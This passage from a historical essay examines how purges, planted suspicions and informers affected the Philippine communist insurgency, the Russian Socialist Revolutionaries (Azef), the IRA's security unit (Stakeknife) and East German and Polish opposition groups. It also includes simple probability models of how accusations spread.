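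In the growing example, a forger has to supply only the first suspect, and the group's interrogators produce the other 510. The purge could still end early by chance, if the first few suspects named only people who were never interrogated. If the group decides separately on each person named, with an even chance of interrogation, that happens about 9% of the time. With two planted suspects, the chance falls below 1%. In the dying example, the forger would have to plant ten suspects to get about fifty interrogations.

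The calculation does not depend on whether the suspects are guilty. A purge can grow just as quickly in a group with no traitors, and a genuine spy can start one as easily as a forged letter. It slows when the group runs out of new people to accuse, or when its leaders reduce m or p. They can reduce m by forbidding torture, since people under less pressure will invent fewer accomplices, or reduce p by refusing to arrest anyone on a confession alone. With four names per suspect, p has to fall below a quarter for the purge to shrink.

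### The Philippine purges

The Communist Party of the Philippines (CPP) and its guerrillas, the New People's Army (NPA), carried out similar purges in the 1980s. They were fighting the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos and, from February 1986, the elected government of Corazon Aquino. Party members called suspected spies "deep penetration agents".

Such agents did exist. *Cruelty as Policy* (Alporha and Abinales, 2023) translates an internal NPA memorandum from February 1983 about infiltration on the border between Quezon and Bicol, southeast of Manila. In late 1981, an activist let slip that he was connected with military intelligence. His advisers thought little of it, but the local leadership investigated, and eventually one captured agent named another, who revealed a network. By the NPA's count, 26 infiltrators had entered the local party by the end of 1981. Some of these details came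 from interrogations and may be wrong, but the activist's first slip did not come from an interrogation.

The military also used deception. According to the memorandum, one unit staged an activist's "escape" and gave him an M-16 rifle to prove his sincerity to the guerrillas. Another agency planned to form a separate NPA unit under its own agent to commit crimes in the guerrillas' name. The memorandum also accuses the military of murdering villagers who refused to become informers and then labelling the dead as informers. This would be a clear case of framing, but the accusation comes from the military's enemy.

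The NPA's advice on spotting infiltrators was much less convincing than its evidence that they existed. Suspicious conduct included acting alone, doing badly in sessions of criticism and self-criticism, making little progress at work and spending days in a few houses doing nothing. Infiltrators liked to recruit new members and people with a grudge against the leadership, problems with family, love or health, or relatives in the military, a description that must have fitted a large part of any guerrilla army.

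Still, the memorandum contained some sensible precautions. It required investigators to have clean records and to know the personal histories of the people they investigated. It reserved the harshest punishment for ringleaders and active agents. The party could keep minor recruits in their units unarmed and under watch, send them home, or order them out of the guerrilla zone. Alporha and Abinales observe that these guidelines failed when the purges spread across the country, and that nobody has explained why.

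They reprint a table of the campaigns compiled by the writer Alex de Jong:

| Campaign | When and where | Reported toll |
|---|---|---|
| Kadena de Amor | 1981–82, Quezon–Bicol border | about 30 killed |
| Oplan Takipsilim | 1984, Quezon province | about 30 killed |
| Kampanyang Ahos | July 1985–86, Mindanao | over 1,500 arrested and tortured, over 800 killed |
| Operation Missing Link | 1988, four provinces near Manila | 112 arrested and tortured, 66 killed |
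| Olympia | 1988–89, Manila and national organisations | no figures |

The figures are uncertain. The 1983 memorandum, as translated, lists only two infiltrators punished and 15 "neutralised" in the first campaign, though it also mentions the killing of a lieutenant and several of his companions. In their own text, Alporha and Abinales give the totals of 1,500 and 800 for all the purges. They date Missing Link to 1985 and report sixty executions in it. The later date is probably right, because one survivor of Missing Link did not join the NPA until the late 1980s.

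Kampanyang Ahos, or "Campaign Garlic", was named after the folk remedy against vampires. Jones, in *Terrible Time*, traces its origins to late 1984, when party leaders in northern Mindanao, the southern island, grew suspicious after several NPA operations failed. *Hunting Specters*, a study by de Jong, adds that the regional leadership approved an island-wide purge after judging Takipsilim a success. That judgment was unreliable, because a purge that uses torture will produce confessions that seem to justify it.

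Bulatlat (2002) reports that a caretaker committee in Mindanao adopted policies in July 1985 that allowed the torture of suspects, with the approval of two senior leaders, Benjamin de Vera and Ricardo Reyes. The article is sympathetic to the party, which has tended to blame the purges on cadres who lost its later factional battles. But other accounts also describe permission from above. Political officers could use "hard tactics", meaning torture. They acted as judge and executioner in the same case, and the accused had no right of appeal.

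One mention in a confession put a member under surveillance, and two led to arrest. At first, this rule would work as a safeguard. If suspects in a party of 1,000 named people at random, the first 100 names would produce only about five people named at least twice, but 1,000 names would produce about 264. If each suspect gives five names, m × p, the average number of new arrests per interrogation, rises above 1 after about 260 names, or some 52 interrogations. A forger with one planted suspect would therefore probably fail, but leaders who began with mass arrests could cross the threshold on their own. In practice, second mentions come much sooner, because real suspects name the same friends and commanders, and interrogators suggest names to them.

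Desertions added to the damage done by the killings. According to Abinales's figures, party membership in Mindanao fell from 9,000 to 3,000 in three months, and the NPA's forces there shrank from sixteen companies to two. Even if all of the 800 or so dead were party members in Mindanao, most of the 6,000 lost members must have left. Jones estimates that hundreds of guerrillas and perhaps tens of thousands of civilian supporters deserted between 1985 and 1987. The military and anti-communist vigilantes then counter-attacked, and the guerrillas lost all their bases except those in the northeast of the island.

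Robert Francis Garcia survived one of the later purges in the Quezon–Bicol area. His comrades accused him of being a military infiltrator, tortured him and threatened to execute him, then suddenly let him go. He left the party and wrote *To Suffer Thy Comrades* (2001), which combines his experience with the testimony of other survivors. The survivors describe how prisoners, who had often lived and fought beside their interrogators, learned what the interrogators wanted to hear and supplied it, along with the names of friends.

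The party's leaders stopped the purges around the end of 1988, more than three years after Kampanyang Ahos began. Sarmiento (2003), in *“Anti-infiltration” purge campaign*, a series for the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*, reported that the party had disciplined only seven of the cadres responsible.

### Whether a forger was needed

The Philippine purges suggest that a purge can start without planted evidence. Jones and de Jong can explain the start of Kampanyang Ahos through failed operations, the fear of real agents and the example of an earlier purge. In *Hunting Specters*, de Jong adds that the party saw history as a struggle between itself and reaction, so it blamed setbacks on enemy agents or on members failing in their historical role. He rejects the idea that the purges of the later 1980s were a cover for factional ambition, because no organised group in the party gained from them.

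Léger still mattered. Kabylia was the wilaya the French most wanted to break, and he gave its commanders a real betrayal to investigate just as a prisoner was arriving with false names. Without him, there might have been no purge in 1958, or a much smaller one. But it was Amirouche and his officers who decided to torture the people Rosa named and to arrest the people those suspects named in turn. Amirouche seems to have had doubts about these decisions, since he asked Tunis for an inquiry. An investigator from outside the wilaya, with no friends or enemies among the suspects, might have noticed how much of the evidence came from the interrogations themselves.

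## State agents in trusted posts: Azef and Stakeknife

Yevno Azef ran assassinations for Russia's Socialist Revolutionary Party while the tsar's secret police, the Okhrana, paid him to inform on it. The party refused for years to believe warnings about him, and it took an outsider to expose him. Some seventy years later, the British Army recruited an agent codenamed Stakeknife in the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), where he worked in the unit that hunted informers.

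### Azef and the Combat Organisation

In 1893 Azef, a Russian student in Germany, offered to inform on his fellow Russian students for money. He helped found the Socialist Revolutionary Party and became deputy head of its Combat Organisation, a small group that killed officials. Another informer betrayed its leader, Grigory Gershuni, in 1903, and Azef took over.

In July 1904 Azef's men killed Vyacheslav Plehve, the interior minister, who was ultimately in charge of the police paying Azef. The following February they killed Grand Duke Sergei, the tsar's uncle. The two assassinations gave Azef enormous prestige in the party. He also regularly betrayed revolutionaries to the police, including 17 of his own subordinates in 1905 alone. The historian Anna Geifman, in *Entangled in Terror*, argues that he served the police more faithfully than the usual picture of a man cheating both sides suggests.

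### The letter of 1905

A student accused Azef of spying as early as 1903, and a panel of writers cleared him. In the late summer of 1905, a woman delivered an anonymous letter to a party member in St Petersburg. It warned of two spies, a former exile called "T." and an engineer whose name was Azef's, slightly misspelled, and it listed people and operations each had betrayed. The author was an Okhrana official, Leonid Menshchikov, though the party didn't learn this for years. Boris Savinkov, Azef's deputy, writes in his memoirs that the recipient showed the letter to Azef. Azef replied that T. must be Nikolai Tatarov and that the engineer was him.

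The party set up a commission to investigate Tatarov. He had been spending freely on a publishing venture, and people he named as his backers denied giving him the money. He had also lied about where he was staying. Tatarov told Savinkov that a relative in the police had identified Azef as the real traitor, but Savinkov thought this was slander from a guilty man. In April 1906 a member of the Combat Organisation stabbed Tatarov to death on Savinkov's orders.

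Nobody investigated Azef in the same way. His comrades thought the police had invented the charge against him to ruin the party's best organiser. They had some reason to think so, because in the 1880s the police officer Georgy Sudeikin had told his agents to spread accusations that the most dangerous revolutionaries were spies, a tactic now called snitch-jacketing.

But the letter had turned out to be right about Tatarov. If the police had forged it, they had given up a real agent to make a lie about Azef more believable. Suppose the party had at first thought the letter equally likely to be forged or honest, and that one forger in ten would give up a real agent. An honest informant would always name a real spy, so learning that Tatarov was one should have raised the odds to ten to one that the letter was honest.

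Azef's comrades started from very different odds, because they could not imagine a police agent killing the minister in charge of the police. If they put the odds against his guilt at a million to one, evidence ten times more likely to appear if he were guilty than if he were innocent would only shorten them to a hundred thousand to one. They wrongly assumed that an agent does only what his employers want. Azef was deceiving the party about his police work, and he could also deceive the police about a plot.

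Azef also gained credit by acting against other informers. In February 1906 he learned that Father Gapon, a popular hero of the 1905 revolution, was in contact with the police, and he ordered Gapon's death. Azef's comrades must have seen this as further proof of his loyalty.

### Burtsev and the tribunal

Vladimir Burtsev edited a magazine about the history of the revolutionary movement. In 1906 Mikhail Bakai, an Okhrana officer who sympathised with the revolutionaries, told him that the police had a spy among the party's leaders. Bakai knew the spy only by his codename, Raskin. Burtsev later saw Azef riding through St Petersburg in an open cab while most revolutionaries were in hiding, and began to suspect that he was Raskin. The sighting justified suspicion but was weak evidence, since Azef might just have been reckless.

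Burtsev needed somebody who knew Raskin's real name. Alexei Lopukhin had been director of police until 1905, when he resigned after the grand duke's assassination. In September 1908 Burtsev made sure he was in the same carriage as Lopukhin on a train leaving Cologne. He told Lopukhin everything he had learned and said that the spy was Azef, which Lopukhin confirmed.

Burtsev sent his case to the party's Central Committee, which brought him before a tribunal for slandering Azef. Three veteran revolutionaries, Vera Figner, German Lopatin and Prince Kropotkin, heard the case in Paris for about a month. Azef's colleagues recited his record and argued that the police were using Bakai against him. This was a reasonable concern, because a forged accusation, like a true one, would have come from someone in the Okhrana. Burtsev then told the judges, in confidence, about his conversation on the train.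 They concluded that the party had to take the charge seriously.

Azef found out that Lopukhin was Burtsev's source and travelled secretly to St Petersburg to press him to retract. Lopukhin instead told Andrei Argunov, a former mentor of Azef's in the party, about the visit, then went to London and repeated his story to three party representatives. Azef claimed he had been in Berlin at the time and produced a hotel bill, but the party checked the alibi and found it false.

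In January 1909 three party members confronted Azef at his flat in Paris and gave him until the next day to explain himself. He fled to Germany that night. The Russian government exiled Lopukhin to Siberia for exposing Azef.

Lopukhin was a better witness than an anonymous letter-writer because he had been in a position to know, and he had much to lose and little obvious to gain. Still, a former director of police could have been part of a police plot, and some in the party thought he was. The party settled the matter by checking his claim that Azef had visited him. An innocent man might have gone to plead with Lopukhin, but he would have had no good reason to fake an alibi for the trip.

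### How far the fear of forgery protected Azef

Azef survived so long partly because his comrades admired his record. They knew about police tricks, yet they investigated Tatarov on the strength of the same letter that accused Azef. Possible forgery gave them a respectable reason to dismiss an accusation against Azef that they already found incredible, though the same reason could have been used to dismiss almost any accusation. When members in Saratov passed on another warning from a police source in 1907, the leadership again did nothing.

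The possibility that the letter was forged was a good reason not to kill Azef in 1905, but it did not justify leaving him in charge without an inquiry. Members could have used the letter's list of betrayals to work out who had known about each of the lost people and operations, without having to trust its author.

Azef's rank would have made that test less useful, because the head of the Combat Organisation was supposed to know about its operations. A junior member who had known about every betrayed operation would have looked very suspicious. Azef's colleagues would also have struggled to set a trap for him, because he expected to approve any operation they might use as bait. Burtsev could look for evidence and talk to policemen without needing approval from Azef or the party.

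### The agent in the IRA's security unit

The IRA's Internal Security Unit vetted recruits and investigated operations that had gone wrong. It also interrogated suspected informers and killed those whom an IRA court martial condemned. Its nickname was the "nutting squad" because it shot many of its victims in the head.

Operation Kenova, an independent police investigation, began examining Stakeknife's part in this in 2016. Jon Boutcher led it until 2023, when Sir Iain Livingstone took over. The Police Service of Northern Ireland published the interim report in March 2024 and the final report in December 2025. The *Kenova Final Report* (2025) dates the agent's recruitment to the late 1970s, apparently because he feared prosecution or wanted money. He worked for the Force Research Unit, which ran the Army's agents in Northern Ireland. The unit gave him a dedicated team, based in an office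 known as the "Rat Hole", and a telephone line that soldiers staffed day and night. For about a decade, he met his handlers every seven or eight days on average. Kenova recovered 3,517 reports containing his intelligence.

Many of these reports were about crimes he was taking part in. In one case he told his handlers when the unit would abduct a man and where it would hold him. He then helped extract a signed confession and asked members of the IRA's ruling Army Council whether to execute him. The FRU told the police about this only after the murder. In another case, his information led the security forces to declare the area around the interrogation out of bounds, which kept patrols away. They lifted the restriction the day after the unit killed its prisoner.

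Black's article *UK government’s continuing refusal to name Stakeknife ‘deeply insulting’ to victims* links Stakeknife to at least 14 murders and 15 abductions. No court has tried these allegations. Kenova sent prosecutors 29 files, most naming Stakeknife as a suspect, but none led to a prosecution.

### What the state knew

Senior officers in the Special Branch of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), then Northern Ireland's police force, knew about Stakeknife from the start. They received much of his intelligence, sometimes in time to act. In one case they knew when and where the unit would abduct a man, but judged that it would not harm him and did not warn him. The security forces were already watching the first house, but they called off the surveillance. After the murder, senior Special Branch officers prevented detectives from searching the house.

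The Army and the police blamed each other for such failures. The FRU marked some reports to prevent Special Branch from passing them on, and Special Branch officers told Kenova that these markings had kept them from acting on the intelligence. Army witnesses replied that using the intelligence was the police's job. Both agencies could have passed on a warning without revealing its source, since procedures for doing so already existed.

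MI5, the domestic security service, had long claimed a smaller role. In spring 2024, after prosecutors had made their decisions, it found files showing that it had known Stakeknife's identity and his role in the security unit from the start. The FRU's commander briefed MI5's senior representative in Northern Ireland every four to six weeks on his most significant cases, including Stakeknife. MI5 had early doubts, and recorded that the RUC thought the agent "an unreliable, mercenary petty criminal". Kenova found no sign that MI5 officers had taken their concerns to anyone more senior.

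The files also described two occasions when the FRU took Stakeknife on holiday, by military aircraft and with military identification, while the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder. Helen Ball, a retired senior police officer whom MI5 asked to review the late disclosure, found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld the files, but she did not interview retired staff who had managed them. By then, the law barred Kenova from conducting its own investigation. Newsday (2025) reports that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, apologised for the delay and also maintained that nobody had deliberately withheld the files.

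### Lives saved and lost

Boutcher, who had reviewed about 90% of Stakeknife's written reports, estimated that the agent had saved between high single figures and low double figures of lives. Supporters of the operation had claimed hundreds. He thought keeping the agent in place had probably led to more deaths than it prevented. If the agent saved ten lives, the Army collected around 350 reports for each life saved, though many of the reports recorded only gossip or a sighting in the street.

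The number of lives lost is harder to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Stakeknife had never become an agent, the unit might have killed some of the same people with another interrogator, and the state would have known less about the danger they were in. But he was an agent, and the Army could have used his reports to rescue people or helped the police to arrest him. Compared with those choices, the toll includes people the state failed to warn and people he harmed while it protected him. Boutcher published no case-by-case calculation of the deaths, so his comparison is a judgement, although he had seen far more of the evidence than the people who claimed that Stakeknife had saved hundreds of lives.

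### What a corrupt investigator can do

The unit's leaders and the Army Council depended on its interrogators for most of what they knew about a suspect. They might see a signed confession or hear a tape, but an interrogator could get either from an innocent person, as happened on a much larger scale in the purges in Algeria and the Philippines. One victim's family received a handwritten confession in the post. Decades later, Kenova matched DNA from the envelope's flap to a known IRA member. This was evidence of who had sent the letter, but not of whether the confession was true.

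A traitor in this position also has a motive to accuse the wrong person. When his own reports cause an operation to fail, he can blame somebody else, and Stakeknife belonged to the unit that investigated failures. Some people suspect that the IRA killed Thomas Oliver, a County Louth farmer, in 1991 to conceal Stakeknife's role, but nobody has proved it. The authorities have officially denied that Seamus Morgan, Brian McNally and Jean McConville, whom the IRA also killed, were agents. Kenova cites these denials in its argument about secrecy and does not attribute the three deaths to Stakeknife.

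An agent among the investigators could in principle protect other agents by steering inquiries away from them or telling his handlers whom to pull out. Police rescued one prisoner because of information from Stakeknife. But every rescue put Stakeknife at risk, because it showed that someone who knew where the prisoner was had talked.

Suppose the unit had nine members, and each of the other eight knew of about half the abductions that the agent knew of. If police rescued one prisoner, about four of those eight could also have given away the location. After three rescues, on average only one other member would have known of all three abductions. After four, there would be about a 60% chance that only the agent had known of them all. A hidden microphone or a talkative householder could confuse a comparison of who knew what, but the agent's handlers could not have counted on that.

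They therefore had a strong reason to let other people die, including other agents. The PSNI report records that in one group of abductions, the FRU considered Stakeknife more important than a victim whom the IRA suspected of informing. Boutcher said the agencies had failed to protect agents who risked their lives for the state. He added that not everyone accused of being an agent had been one.

The unit collected the material on failed operations and suspected informers, and also interrogated the suspects. The IRA could have asked someone outside the unit to compare who had known about each failed operation. This would have taken at least part of the evidence out of the control of an agent inside the unit, though it would not have caught one who was careful to know little or whose handlers seldom acted on his reports.

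Stakeknife's handlers also interfered with the evidence against him in ordinary criminal investigations. According to Kenova's files, they coached him before a police interview, and someone invented an explanation for forensic evidence from the scene. He found someone to give him a false alibi, and one of the accused police officers took the statement. The police then falsely told prosecutors that the victim was unreliable and did not want to testify.

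Missing records later made a prosecution harder. The Ministry of Defence said it had destroyed most of the original documents containing Stakeknife's intelligence. Kenova found copies elsewhere, but prosecutors doubted a court would accept them. The handlers could have confirmed what they had written, but they were also suspects, and prosecutors concluded they could not grant immunity.

### How the two men came to light

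In August 1999 *The Sunday Times* revealed that the Army had an agent in the IRA called Stakeknife. The newspaper's source was Ian Hurst, a former member of the FRU, and the Ministry of Defence obtained injunctions against both him and the newspaper. In May 2003, a website and then newspapers identified the agent as Freddie Scappaticci, a Belfast man alleged to have been a senior member of the security unit. Scappaticci denied on oath that he was the agent, moved to England under a new name and died in March 2023.

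Other evidence supports the identification. In 1993 Scappaticci approached a television programme, *The Cook Report*, to talk about the IRA, and a senior police officer privately told its makers that Scappaticci was a very important Army agent. In 2012 Hurst, posing as a journalist, tricked a retired general into agreeing that Scappaticci was Stakeknife. Kenova established that Scappaticci had told his wife and another woman that he was Stakeknife. Kenova warns against assuming that all of Hurst's claims are accurate, but not all of this evidence depends on him.

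Azef's exposure also began with men who had worked for the police, his secret employers. Menshchikov, Bakai and Lopukhin knew things that the party could not have learned by questioning its own members, and Azef could not stop them from talking. When he tried to silence Lopukhin, he gave the party the proof it needed. Such men would also have been ideal for passing on a police forgery, so the check on Azef's alibi was very important.

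The Socialist Revolutionaries made that check while Azef was still working against them. Stakeknife's public exposure came too late to help the IRA or the people its unit had killed. By the early 1990s he was meeting his handlers less often, and they judged that his influence in the IRA had weakened. He stopped informing later that decade. He could not control Hurst's disclosure, but the state still held most of the records that could confirm it and was willing to go to court to prevent further leaks.

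### The refusal to name Stakeknife

The government has not officially confirmed that Scappaticci was Stakeknife. Under its policy of "neither confirm nor deny", it normally refuses to say whether anyone was an agent. According to Westminster Brief's *Northern Ireland Troubles*, ministers argue that publicly identifying any agent, living or dead, undermines the whole policy, which they consider vital to national security. They also called the conduct Kenova described deeply disturbing.

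Livingstone supports the policy in general but thinks the government should make an exception here. Scappaticci is dead, and most people already believe he was the agent. Refusing to confirm his name would hardly reassure a potential informer who was frightened by the case. The state has also identified other agents who committed serious crimes, including Brian Nelson, and Kenova found no evidence that this had deterred new recruits. The government worries more about precedent, because each exception makes the next refusal harder to defend.

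In December 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled, in a case about the murder of Paul Thompson, that a coroner could not disclose summaries of evidence from secret security files. In *Paul Thompson* (2025), Hilary Benn, the Northern Ireland secretary, said the government would consider what the judgment meant for Kenova's request before deciding. On 9 February 2026 the House of Commons Northern Ireland Affairs Committee called on the government to name Stakeknife, saying this was "strongly in the public interest" (The Irish Times, *UK government should formally name Stakeknife, Westminster committee urges*, 2026). The government said it could not yet respond, citing continuing litigation and the Thompson judgment. Benn told the Commons two days later that the government was still considering the matter.

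The policy also affects the families of people whom the IRA killed as informers. Unless the state makes an exception, as it did for Morgan, McNally and McConville, it will not tell a family that the accusation was false. Without those answers, nobody outside the state can work out how many of the unit's victims were informers and how many were innocent.

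## Open opposition groups in East Germany and Poland

The Socialist Revolutionaries and the IRA killed people, so they had to hide their members and plans, and one traitor could do great damage. The opposition groups of East Germany and Poland in the 1970s and 1980s were unarmed, and many worked openly under their members' real names. They faced powerful secret police forces. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people.

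### Decomposition

In the 1970s the East German government wanted recognition and trade abroad, and political trials embarrassed it. The Stasi came to rely on *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), secretly disrupting people's lives and relationships until they stopped opposing the state. Erich Mielke, the minister in charge, issued the rules for this in January 1976 as Directive 1/76. Its opening pages, translated as Mielke's *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”* (1976), tell officers to stop "hostile-negative forces" before they can have any effect.

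A case usually began with a hint that somebody had broken the law, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. Officers then made inquiries about the person's family, friends and colleagues and wrote a "plan of measures", which could include decomposition. The directive also allowed them to close a case by decomposition instead of prosecution.

For groups, it prescribed creating mistrust and mutual suspicion, sharpening rivalries by exploiting members' weaknesses, and keeping the group busy with its own problems. Officers could use anonymous letters and phone calls, rumours about particular members, photographs of real or staged meetings, and official summonses with or without a believable reason. They could also pretend that someone had uncovered one of the Stasi's own operations. This gave them an easy way to snitch-jacket members, since a group that found signs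 of a secret operation would naturally look for the informer behind it.

To ruin a reputation, officers were to mix true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. The FBI's rumour about the draft counsellor in San Diego had worked in much the same way.

The German text, the MfS's *Richtlinie 1/76* (1976), also tells officers to use informers to watch suspects at work, at home and in their free time, and to prepare ways of placing informers in hostile groups or drawing members away from them. The Stasi taught "operative psychology" at its own law college. *Zersetzung* (2025), from Brandenburg's commissioner for the legacy of the dictatorship (LAkD), notes that people could fairly easily recognise trouble at work as repression but found it much harder to recognise a plan to destroy their marriage.

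The Stasi had such a plan for Gerd and Ulrike Poppe, who helped found peace and human rights groups in East Berlin. Their case was codenamed "Zirkel" (circle). Officers wanted informers to encourage Ulrike Poppe to leave her husband, and one informer was to court her. Each step had an innocent explanation, because friends do sympathise with complaints about husbands. If the couple had guessed what was happening, they would have had to suspect their real friends as well as the false ones. Both were still prominent in the opposition in 1989.

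### Informers in the East German groups

The Poppes belonged to the Initiative for Peace and Human Rights, a small group that started in the winter of 1985–86. Several people in and around it were informers, including Monika Haeger, Reiner Dietrich and Ibrahim Böhme. Böhme had been an informer since the late 1960s, and the people he reported on included the poet Reiner Kunze. In October 1989 he helped found a Social Democratic party, and he led it into the free election of March 1990. He resigned soon afterwards, when the press reported his Stasi past. He denied it until his death, even after Kunze published extracts from his own file.

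Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended dissidents and conscientious objectors, had been an informer since 1965. His clients had to tell him things they would have told nobody else. In early 1988 he represented the singer Stephan Krawczyk and the director Freya Klier while they were in prison, and helped persuade them to leave for West Germany. He became chairman of another new party, Democratic Awakening, and resigned four days before the election.

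Good information did not always help the Stasi. In November 1987 it raided the Environmental Library, which had a printing press in the parish rooms of an East Berlin church. The Stasi, which had Dietrich among its sources, expected to catch people printing the Initiative's illegal newspaper. But that printing was delayed, and officers found people printing the library's newsletter, which counted as internal church material. Supporters held vigils, Western television reported them, and within days the state released the people it had arrested.

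In May 1989 East German opposition groups observed the vote count in local elections and showed that the government had falsified the result. In September the founders of New Forum signed a public appeal for dialogue, and about 200,000 people had added their names by the end of the year. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them. The opposition then took part in the Round Table talks that prepared free elections, and citizens occupied the Stasi's offices.

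That June the Stasi had counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members. It knew the activists well, but its informers could tell it little about tens of thousands of people who had never joined a group. Informers also had to do useful work to keep their comrades' trust, so Böhme helped build a party that challenged the Communists' monopoly of power. Still, the groups had remained small for most of the decade, perhaps partly because of decomposition.

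### The Workers' Defence Committee

Poland had an open opposition group much earlier. In June 1976 the government announced steep rises in food prices, and workers protested in Radom and Ursus. The police beat and arrested many of them. People from Warsaw who wanted to help went to the trials, but secret police agents filled the corridors, taking photographs and listening. A participant interviewed by Web of Stories recalls that the defendants' families did not trust the strangers who approached them.

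In September 1976, fourteen people announced the Workers' Defence Committee, known by its Polish initials as KOR. Its members ranged from a priest to the former communist Jacek Kuroń. Olaszek (2022) calls openness KOR's fundamental principle. KOR published its members' names and even their addresses under its documents, and kept only the printing secret. It relied on a pre-war law that let citizens form such committees in an emergency without permission.

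The published names let frightened families check who was offering them help and made KOR's statements harder to forge. According to Skorzynski (2011), every member had to approve each document, so anyone who doubted a statement could ask any of them. Jan Józef Lipski, a founding member, writes in *KOR*, an excerpt from his history published in Dissent, that members alone were responsible for their own political writings. An attack on Kuroń's opinions was therefore not automatically an attack on KOR.

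The committee told people to give the police their personal details and refuse to answer anything else. This was hard. Lipski (2006) remarks in *KOR* that opposition members weren't always so intelligent and secret policemen were usually not idiots. Anyone who gave in and agreed to inform was supposed to tell the others.

*Gracze* (Spałek, 2003), a study of the secret police files on KOR, describes how officers recruited a man in 1978 after detaining him at Warsaw's central station, where he admitted that he knew KOR's leaders. They gave him the codename "Marek" and promised him rewards. They planned to arrest him repeatedly, for 48 hours at a time, so that Kuroń would trust him. Later they would pretend to obstruct his passport application, then send him on a fake holiday to West Germany to find out whether Kuroń was passing material there. After some years, they planned to have him publish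 articles discrediting KOR.

Marek told the committee all this at the flat of Aniela Steinsbergowa, a lawyer and founding member. The account comes from the secret police's record of that conversation, so either a microphone or an informer was in the room. His confession still spoiled the operation, and KOR could accept it without punishing him. In the guerrilla groups of Algeria or the Philippines, a man who admitted agreeing to spy would have been in serious danger, so he would have had good reason to keep quiet.

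### Suspicion without a purge

KOR's members could be quick to suspect people. Their main suspect was Leszek Moczulski, a leader of the rival Movement for Defence of Human and Civic Rights (ROPCiO), founded in March 1977. They distrusted him partly because they believed that in 1968 he had written an article hostile to protesting students. He denied writing it. Józef Rybicki, who had commanded sabotage units in the wartime resistance, called him a police plant. Kuroń and Adam Michnik, another prominent member, called him a secret policeman and a thief.

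KOR was much more careful about acting on accusations than about making them. In October 1977, when it demanded the reinstatement of people who had lost their jobs for opposition activity, it included Moczulski. Some members objected that this vouched for his character when he did not deserve it. The majority thought that leaving him out would suggest that KOR defended only its friends. Lipski argued that Moczulski had suffered repression like the rest of them, and that it was not KOR's job to issue moral verdicts.

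By September 1977 other opposition circles were keeping their distance from KOR because of the way it was fighting ROPCiO, and Michnik admitted that KOR's members had said unpleasant things unnecessarily. The secret police had begun to aggravate the quarrel that summer. Spałek does not describe particular forgeries, so it is hard to tell how much they added to a rivalry that was already bitter.

In more than 3,300 pages, he found only one accusation that a member of KOR itself was an informer. That member, Rybicki, had grown more independent, and by 1980, according to a police report, colleagues regarded his passport for a trip to Canada as proof that he was collaborating. This was poor evidence, because the ministry that ran the secret police also controlled passports and could have given one to anybody it wanted to discredit. The plan for Marek included passport trouble to make him look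 genuine. Rybicki's former colleagues continued to respect him publicly for decades.

### What the police knew

Spałek studied the files of a case codenamed "Gracze" (players), which the secret police opened in September 1976. The police aimed to cut KOR's contact with workers, stop its aid and break up the opposition. Their reports on meetings are nearly verbatim. Lipski had regretted that KOR kept no minutes, and he believed the police knew little beyond what people foolishly gave away. Another member, Seweryn Blumsztajn, thought there were no informers inside because the members were all friends. Spałek concludes that both were wrong about how much the police knew.

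The police therefore knew about many quarrels they could exploit, and about many of KOR's plans in advance. This was harmful even though KOR operated openly, because members had expected to speak in confidence about money, rivals and each other.

But prosecutors found the information difficult to use in court. In a document from January 1980, they complained that opposition members now refused to explain anything during investigations. A name printed on a statement was not enough, because the person named could say somebody had added it without permission. Prosecutors also could not present secret surveillance material in court. They needed witnesses who had dealt with the accused directly, which in practice meant exposing informers.

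The state had tried arrests in May 1977, when it jailed nine of KOR's most active members and associates. Others took over their work, and an amnesty freed the nine that summer. By autumn 1978 officials in the interior ministry no longer thought a crackdown necessary, apparently because they believed they had KOR under close control. If so, the informers and microphones may have helped KOR survive.

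### The Solidarity underground

In August 1980 strikes forced the government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about ten million members. KOR's members worked in it as advisers and organisers, and some of Solidarity's other leaders distrusted them. That autumn the union activist Krzysztof Wyszkowski heard Kuroń suggest a colleague, Bogdan Borusewicz, for a senior post. Wyszkowski misunderstood and phoned another adviser to say that the two men were planning a coup. Kuroń thought this led Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's chairman, to start distrusting him, much as a forged letter might have.

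On 13 December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law, and over the next year it interned 9,736 people. Activists who avoided internment formed an underground leadership that relied on couriers, mail drops and hidden flats, and so gave up much of KOR's openness. *Konspira* (Lopinski, Moskit and Wilk, 1990) collects interviews with several of them, conducted while they were in hiding or soon afterwards.

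Zbigniew Bujak, the Warsaw leader, recalled that on the evening before the arrests someone, he couldn't remember who, had proposed that nobody leave the national commission's meeting early without its permission. He thought the secret police might have been behind the proposal, but allowed that people might simply have sensed that something important was happening. Bujak escaped because a friend insisted on catching a train home that night instead of going back to the hotel. In a more suspicious movement, his escape might have counted against him. He stayed free until May 1986.

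The underground recorded what it had learned in *The Little Conspirator*, a manual that probably dates from spring 1982. Bielecki, its main author, lists the three chapters in an interview also titled *The Little Conspirator*: "How to Plot", "Citizen Versus Secret Police" and "Interrogation Game". The lawyer Jan Olszewski had already used the second title for a pamphlet he wrote for the opposition in the 1970s. The new group had to hide, but its members still needed KOR's training in how to face an interrogator.

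The secret police responded by printing false issues of underground newspapers and using informers to run a rival to the real underground leadership. Readers could no longer check a statement by phoning the people named on it, as they could with KOR's documents. The underground press needed trusted distributors instead, and a forger who got in among them could exploit readers' trust in them.

The forgers also targeted Wałęsa. In the early 1980s they forged evidence that he was a paid informer and passed copies to the Norwegian embassy, hoping to keep him from winning the Nobel Peace Prize. He won it in 1983. Unlike in an ordinary case of snitch-jacketing, the target probably had been an informer earlier. Cenckiewicz's *Lech Wałęsa jako tajný spolupracovník s krycím jménem „Bolek“* uses secret police archives to reconstruct his cooperation between 1970 and 1976, before he became Solidarity's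 leader.

### Whether openness was the defence

An open group has less to lose from an informer, so it can demand better evidence before it acts on an accusation. Let p be the probability that an accused member is guilty, L the harm of keeping a real informer and C the harm of expelling a loyal member. Expulsion does less expected harm than doing nothing when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L).

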